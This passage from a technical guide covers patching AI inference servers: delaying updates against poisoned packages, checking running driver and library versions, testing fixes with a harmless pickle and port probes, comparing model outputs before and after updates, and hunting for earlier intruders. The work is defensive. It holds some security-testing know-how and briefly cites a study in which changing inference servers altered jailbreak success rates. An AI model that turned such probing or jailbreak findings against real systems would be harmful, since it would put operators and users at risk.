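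A week's delay would have kept all of these off a production server. Renovate, Dependabot and the Python installer uv can enforce such a delay by ignoring releases younger than a set age. Supporters point out that the delay costs nothing to set up and works even when nobody on the team can recognise malicious code.

Critics of delaying updates say that every day of delay leaves known flaws open, and that AI makes those days more dangerous. Anthropic advises organisations to shorten their testing and deployment times. Critics also say that waiting works only because other people install the release first. This is partly true, since one of the first people to notice the LiteLLM malware was a developer whose machine ran out of memory because of a bug in the malware. But security companies also scan new packages automatically, and would still do so if everybody waited.

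### Choosing by exposure

Treating routine updates differently from security fixes would resolve much of the dispute. As a rough calculation, if one release in 10,000 is poisoned, a week is long enough for somebody to notice, and a break-in does equal harm whether it comes through a poisoned release or an unpatched flaw, then waiting a week avoids a 0.01% risk of installing a poisoned release.

- On a public server with a flaw that has a 5% chance of being exploited each day, waiting a week adds a risk of 1 − 0.95⁷ = 30%. The operator should update at once.
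- If the release fixes no flaw, waiting adds no risk from attackers, so the operator should wait.
- The two risks are equal when the daily chance of an attack is 0.01% ÷ 7, or about one in 70,000.

The inputs are guesses, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of thousands to change the answer for a public server. This leads to a simple rule:

| What the update does | When to install it |
|---|---|
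| Fixes a flaw that attackers are using, or that strangers can reach, including customers who run their own programs | Start the same day, on a few machines first |
| Fixes a flaw that only trusted staff can reach, with no known attacks | After a week |
| Fixes no known flaw | After a week |

Dependabot's waiting period already works much like this, because it applies to routine updates but not to security ones. But the bot can only identify a security fix if there is an advisory. Hugging Face fixed a serious flaw in transformers 81 days before the CVE appeared. A team that installed only security updates would have stayed vulnerable throughout, while one that installed every update after a week would have had the fix in March. Routine updates are therefore worth installing after a short wait.

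When a fix can't wait, the operator can still reduce the danger of a poisoned release. The version number should match the one in the project's advisory, though this check alone would not expose a hijacked build. The operator should update only the affected package and keep everything else at its recorded version and cryptographic hash, because an urgent update often brings in new releases of other packages. The operator should first install the update on a machine that has no credentials and can make outgoing connections only to the package index. On such a machine, the LiteLLM malware would have had nothing to steal, and its attempts to contact the attacker would have revealed it.

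## Checking that a patch worked

Installing a patch changes files on disk, but the machine stays vulnerable until it runs the new code. A tool that reads only package records will report the machine as fixed before that happens. The operator therefore has to compare the version on disk with the version running, and then test whether the flaw is gone.

### The version on disk and the version running

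| Where old code survives | Version on disk | Version running | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel driver | `modinfo nvidia` | `cat /proc/driver/nvidia/version` | Reload the driver or reboot |
| Library in a running process | The package manager's record | Files marked "deleted" in `/proc/<pid>/maps` | Restart the process |
| Container | Hash of the approved image | Hash of the image the container is using | Replace the container |
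| Machine built from an old template | Version in the template | Version a newly started machine reports | Rebuild the template |

A driver mismatch often goes unnoticed at first, because jobs that started before the update keep working. New jobs may fail with the message "Driver/library version mismatch". Ubuntu's *Troubleshoot your NVIDIA GPU and drivers* recommends searching the kernel log for "API mismatch", which appears beside both version numbers.

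Libraries are harder to check. When a package manager replaces a compiled library, a running process keeps using the old copy, which Linux marks as deleted in the process's list of mapped files. Python source files don't appear in that list, because Python reads them once and closes them. For those, the operator can check whether the process started after the update. A vLLM server also reports its version at `/version`. Starting a second Python program to print the version isn't enough, because that program reads the new files.

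An image's name also doesn't confirm its version, because a machine may have stored an older image under the same name. Some containers use their own copy of NVIDIA's libcuda library. kidbomb notes that the compatibility package for CUDA 12.8 contains libraries from driver 570. If a container's search path points to that copy, the container keeps using it after an update to the host's driver. The path to libcuda in the process's `maps` file shows which copy is in use.

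A machine that passes a patch check can return to the old driver after a reboot. In *Failed to initialize NVML*, Enrico describes a cluster whose machines had driver 375.66 installed but ran 367.48. Reloading the driver fixed the problem until the next restart. The machines were diskless and started from a master server's image, which contained the old driver. Enrico solved the problem by rebuilding that image without the driver. Cloud templates can cause the same problem, so each machine should report its running driver version whenever it joins the cluster, and the scheduler should not assign it work if that version is too old.

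### Testing the fix

A program on the server can list the server's open ports but can't show what a firewall blocks. The operator has to test from every network that should have no access, such as the internet, the office and a container of the kind customers rent. The command `nc -zv` with an address and port tries to connect without sending any data. A closed port should refuse the connection or not answer. IPv4 and IPv6 need separate tests because a firewall rule for one may not cover the other. The operator should also connect from a machine that is allowed in, because a crashed service would pass the tests from blocked networks.

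To check a port that requires authentication, the operator sends a harmless request, such as listing the jobs on Ray, first without credentials and then with them. The server should reject the first request with status 401 or 403 and answer the second. On vLLM, the test should include a path outside `/v1`, where the API key gives no protection.

Testing a model loader requires a file that tries to call a harmless function. The pickle that prints "hello" works well if the operator saves it with `torch.save`. With `weights_only` on, loading should stop with an error that names `print`, and "hello" should not appear. The operator should check which error appears, because a pickle in a newer format than PyTorch expects can fail before the loader reaches the function, without testing the allowlist. Loading the same file without the restriction on an isolated machine should print "hello", which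 confirms that the test file works.

That test covers the allowlist but not every flaw in the loader. For CVE-2025-32434, the operator can try loading an ordinary checkpoint in the old TAR format, which a fixed PyTorch rejects when `weights_only=True` is set. A similar test for `trust_remote_code` uses a private model repository whose Python file only prints a word.

To check the NVIDIAScape fix, the operator can look in a new container's configuration for the line `NVIDIA_CTK_DEBUG=false` under each of the toolkit's hooks, because kidbomb found that line only on patched hosts.

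An operator has no harmless way to test a patch for a memory error in a driver, since running a public exploit could crash the machine or damage data. The operator has to rely on checking which driver version is running, and keep watching for new advisories because the first fixes for the container toolkit and SGLang were incomplete.

### Why answers change after an update

Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition affects the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) has an extreme example in which (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A new driver or library may add the same numbers in a different order. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) warns that results may differ between releases. NVIDIA's documentation has a similar warning for cuBLAS, its matrix multiplication library, as quoted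 in the forum thread *cublasSgemm produces non-trivially different results in CUDA 9.1 vs CUDA 8.0*.

These differences are tiny, but they can change which token a language model picks next when two are almost equally likely. In an example from *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), one run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while another gave "know" 46.64% and "have" 46.65%. Once one token changes, everything after it can change too.

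A model's answers can also change without an update. Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times, with the model always choosing the most likely token, and got 80 different answers. All of them matched for the first 102 tokens. The main reason for the differences was that the server groups requests into batches, and the batch size affects the order in which numbers are added. With code that kept the order fixed, all 1,000 answers were identical, but in a separate speed test the fixed-order version took 42 seconds instead of the usual 26. That is a large slowdown for production, though it can be worthwhile on a test server.

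An operator can't tell how much an update changed a model's output without first measuring how much the old version's output varies between runs. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, measured this variation for attention backends, which are alternative pieces of GPU code for the same step in a model. Repeated runs with one backend gave different text on fewer than 1% of mathematics questions, while switching to another backend changed the text on 52% to 55% of them. A framework update that changes the default backend could therefore change the text of about half of a server's answers, even if the update has no bugs.

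A model's wording can change without making its answers less accurate. In a separate test of prefix caching, which reuses work on the repeated beginnings of prompts, Verma found that the text differed on 34% to 47% of questions across three models, while average accuracy changed by less than one percentage point. Between 1.1% and 2.0% of answers went from right to wrong, and roughly as many went from wrong to right.

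But some changes are bugs. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one in vLLM that cut the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 model by nearly 30% on one test without producing an error. Developers spent months looking for the cause in the wrong places. Anthropic admits in *A postmortem of three recent issues* that it at first had trouble distinguishing users' reports of worse answers from the usual complaints. InfoQ (2025) reports that one of the three bugs, a compiler fault, affected requests to a Claude model for almost two weeks.

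The software's output was sometimes wrong before the patch. NVIDIA's *cuBLAS Patches* lists a fault, introduced in CUDA 12.8, that could produce incorrect results on Blackwell GPUs when they were busy with other work. Comparing outputs from before and after the patch on an idle machine might never trigger this fault, so part of the test should run under a realistic load.

### A comparison before and after

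The old and new versions have to run the same model on the same type and number of GPUs, with the same prompts and settings. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, one model's accuracy varied with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points when only the GPUs and the batch size changed. That test had only 30 questions, so 9 points is about three answers, which is a good reason to use a larger test.

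Dates in prompts can also spoil a comparison. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that the Llama 3.2 template inserts the date, so tests that ran past midnight showed differences on up to 37.6% of prompts that would otherwise have matched. The limit on answer length also affects results. Verma measured an accuracy of 0.08% with a limit of eight tokens and 93.18% with a limit of 1,024.

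*MemVanta* (2026) suggests comparing the model's raw scores for each token first, then its text, then its performance on tasks. *Optimizing PyTorch Inference with LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) gives a common rule for the scores, which allows a difference of 0.01 plus 1% of the value. Scores of 12.00 and 12.10 would pass, since the limit is 0.01 + 0.01 × 12.10 = 0.131. But that difference would be enough to change the answer if another token scored 12.05.

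Gu and colleagues use a better measure for spotting bugs. They run a trusted program at full precision and again at the lower precision that servers use. Then they divide the tested server's distance from the full-precision result by the lower-precision run's distance from it. If those distances are 0.022 and 0.020, the ratio is 1.1, which rounding easily explains. If the server's distance were 0.40 instead, the ratio would be 20, which probably means a bug.

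Suppose a company tests an update on 1,000 questions and sets its limits before seeing any results. These are invented figures:

| Measure | Old version, two runs | New version | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error ratio | 1.0 and 1.0 | 1.1 | 2 |
| Text different from the first run | 1% | 48% | None |
| Correct answers | 910 and 911 | 906 | Loss of 2 points |
| Output tokens per second | 13,400 and 13,350 | 12,900 | Loss of 5% |
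| Time within which 99% of requests get a first token | 90 and 91 ms | 94 ms | Rise of 10% |

Compared with the first run, 16 answers went from right to wrong and 12 from wrong to right. The company needs both numbers to work out how much of the loss could be chance:

- Change in accuracy = (12 − 16) ÷ 1,000 = −0.4 points
- Standard error = √(16 + 12 − 4² ÷ 1,000) ÷ 1,000 = 0.53 points
- 95% range = −0.4 ± 1.96 × 0.53, or −1.4 to +0.6 points

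The whole range is within the two-point limit, and the 3.7% drop in speed is also within its limit, so the update passes. If 40 answers had gone wrong and 12 had improved, the range would be −4.2 to −1.4 points, and the company should stop the rollout and investigate. A stricter limit requires more questions. The company would need about 3,000 to show that a loss of 0.4 points is within a one-point limit.

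The speed test should use normal traffic, because delays may appear only on a busy server. The test can also show that an update has switched off an optimisation. For example, CUDA graphs let the GPU repeat a recorded series of operations, and running without them cut throughput by 38% in one of Verma's tests.

Testing with mathematics questions won't reveal every change that matters. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, found that switching between inference servers changed the success rate of attempts to get around one model's safety training by 8.9 percentage points. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running a fixed set of tests, including tests for refusals and leaks of private data, and judging answers by those criteria rather than by identical wording.

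If a security update fails the comparison, going back to the old version on an exposed port is the worst choice. The company can first keep the new version and try the old attention backend or other old settings. If that doesn't help, it can run the old version behind strict network restrictions while it looks for the cause.

### Looking for an earlier intruder

A patch fixes a flaw but doesn't remove an attacker who has already used it to get in. Installing the patch can also destroy evidence of the attack, because rebooting clears the machine's memory and replacing a container usually deletes its files. Before updating a machine that may have been attacked, the operator should block its outside connections and save its logs, a list of running processes and open connections, and, if possible, a copy of its memory and disk.

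A search of the logs for break-ins should start from the date when the vulnerable software first became reachable, because attacks can begin before the advisory, as the ShadowRay attacks did. If a company keeps logs for only 30 days, finding nothing in them is weak evidence that nobody got in.

1. Logs. The operator looks for requests from unfamiliar addresses, jobs that nobody on the team submitted, new accounts and new scheduled tasks. Repeated GPU driver crashes deserve a look because failed exploits can cause them, though faulty hardware and ordinary bugs are more common causes. Copies of logs on another machine are more reliable, since an intruder with root can edit local ones.

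2. Outbound connections. An inference server normally contacts few outside addresses, so network records can be compared with a short list. Large transfers are especially worrying, because model weights are big and valuable. A steady trickle to one unknown address may be a miner or a program waiting for commands.

3. Credentials. Cloud and Hugging Face records may show someone using the server's keys from elsewhere. The operator should revoke every key the server could read, much as NHN Cloud did, and put new ones only on a clean machine, or the intruder can steal those too.

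4. Model files. The weights, settings and chat template should match hashes stored on another system. If the server held a token that could publish models, the operator also has to check the company's public repositories for unexpected changes. Checkpoints from a training run have no earlier hash to match, so the safest choice is to resume from one saved before the suspected break-in.

The operator should rebuild a machine from a trusted image if there is a credible sign that an intruder gained root, because an intruder with root can alter the tools that would reveal the intrusion. If the intruder reached only a container, replacing the container may be enough, unless the host had a driver or toolkit flaw at the time that allowed an escape. Rebuilding is also sensible when a machine was open to strangers during known attacks and its logs don't cover the period. Rebuilding a server that holds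 no unique data may cost less than investigating it thoroughly.

### The exposure window

The exposure window runs from the disclosure of a flaw to the moment when the last affected machine runs the fix. A company with 200 GPU servers might patch them in three stages:

| Stage | Servers | Days from disclosure to running the fix | Server-days exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test group | 10 | 2 | 20 |
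| Main group | 110 | 5 | 550 |
| Remaining servers | 80 | 12 | 960 |
| **Total** | **200** | **12** | **1,530** |

The window is 12 days, and the average server is exposed for 1,530 ÷ 200 = 7.65 days. Both figures are useful because one forgotten server can lengthen the window without changing the average much. If three of the last 80 servers restart from an old template on day 12 and nobody notices until day 20, the window grows to 20 days, but total exposure rises by only 24 server-days. A company that recorded installations instead of running versions would still report a 12-day window.

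The order of the stages also affects how long servers that strangers can use stay exposed. Suppose 80 of the servers run containers for outside customers. Leaving them until last exposes them for 80 × 12 = 960 server-days, while putting them all in the main group reduces that to 80 × 5 = 400. The window for the whole fleet is 12 days either way.

The count should begin when the flaw is first described publicly. For LMDeploy, that was in the advisory in the project's own repository, which came before the database entry. A firewall rule can protect some servers sooner, but the company should record that date separately and keep counting, because the flaw becomes reachable again if someone removes the rule.
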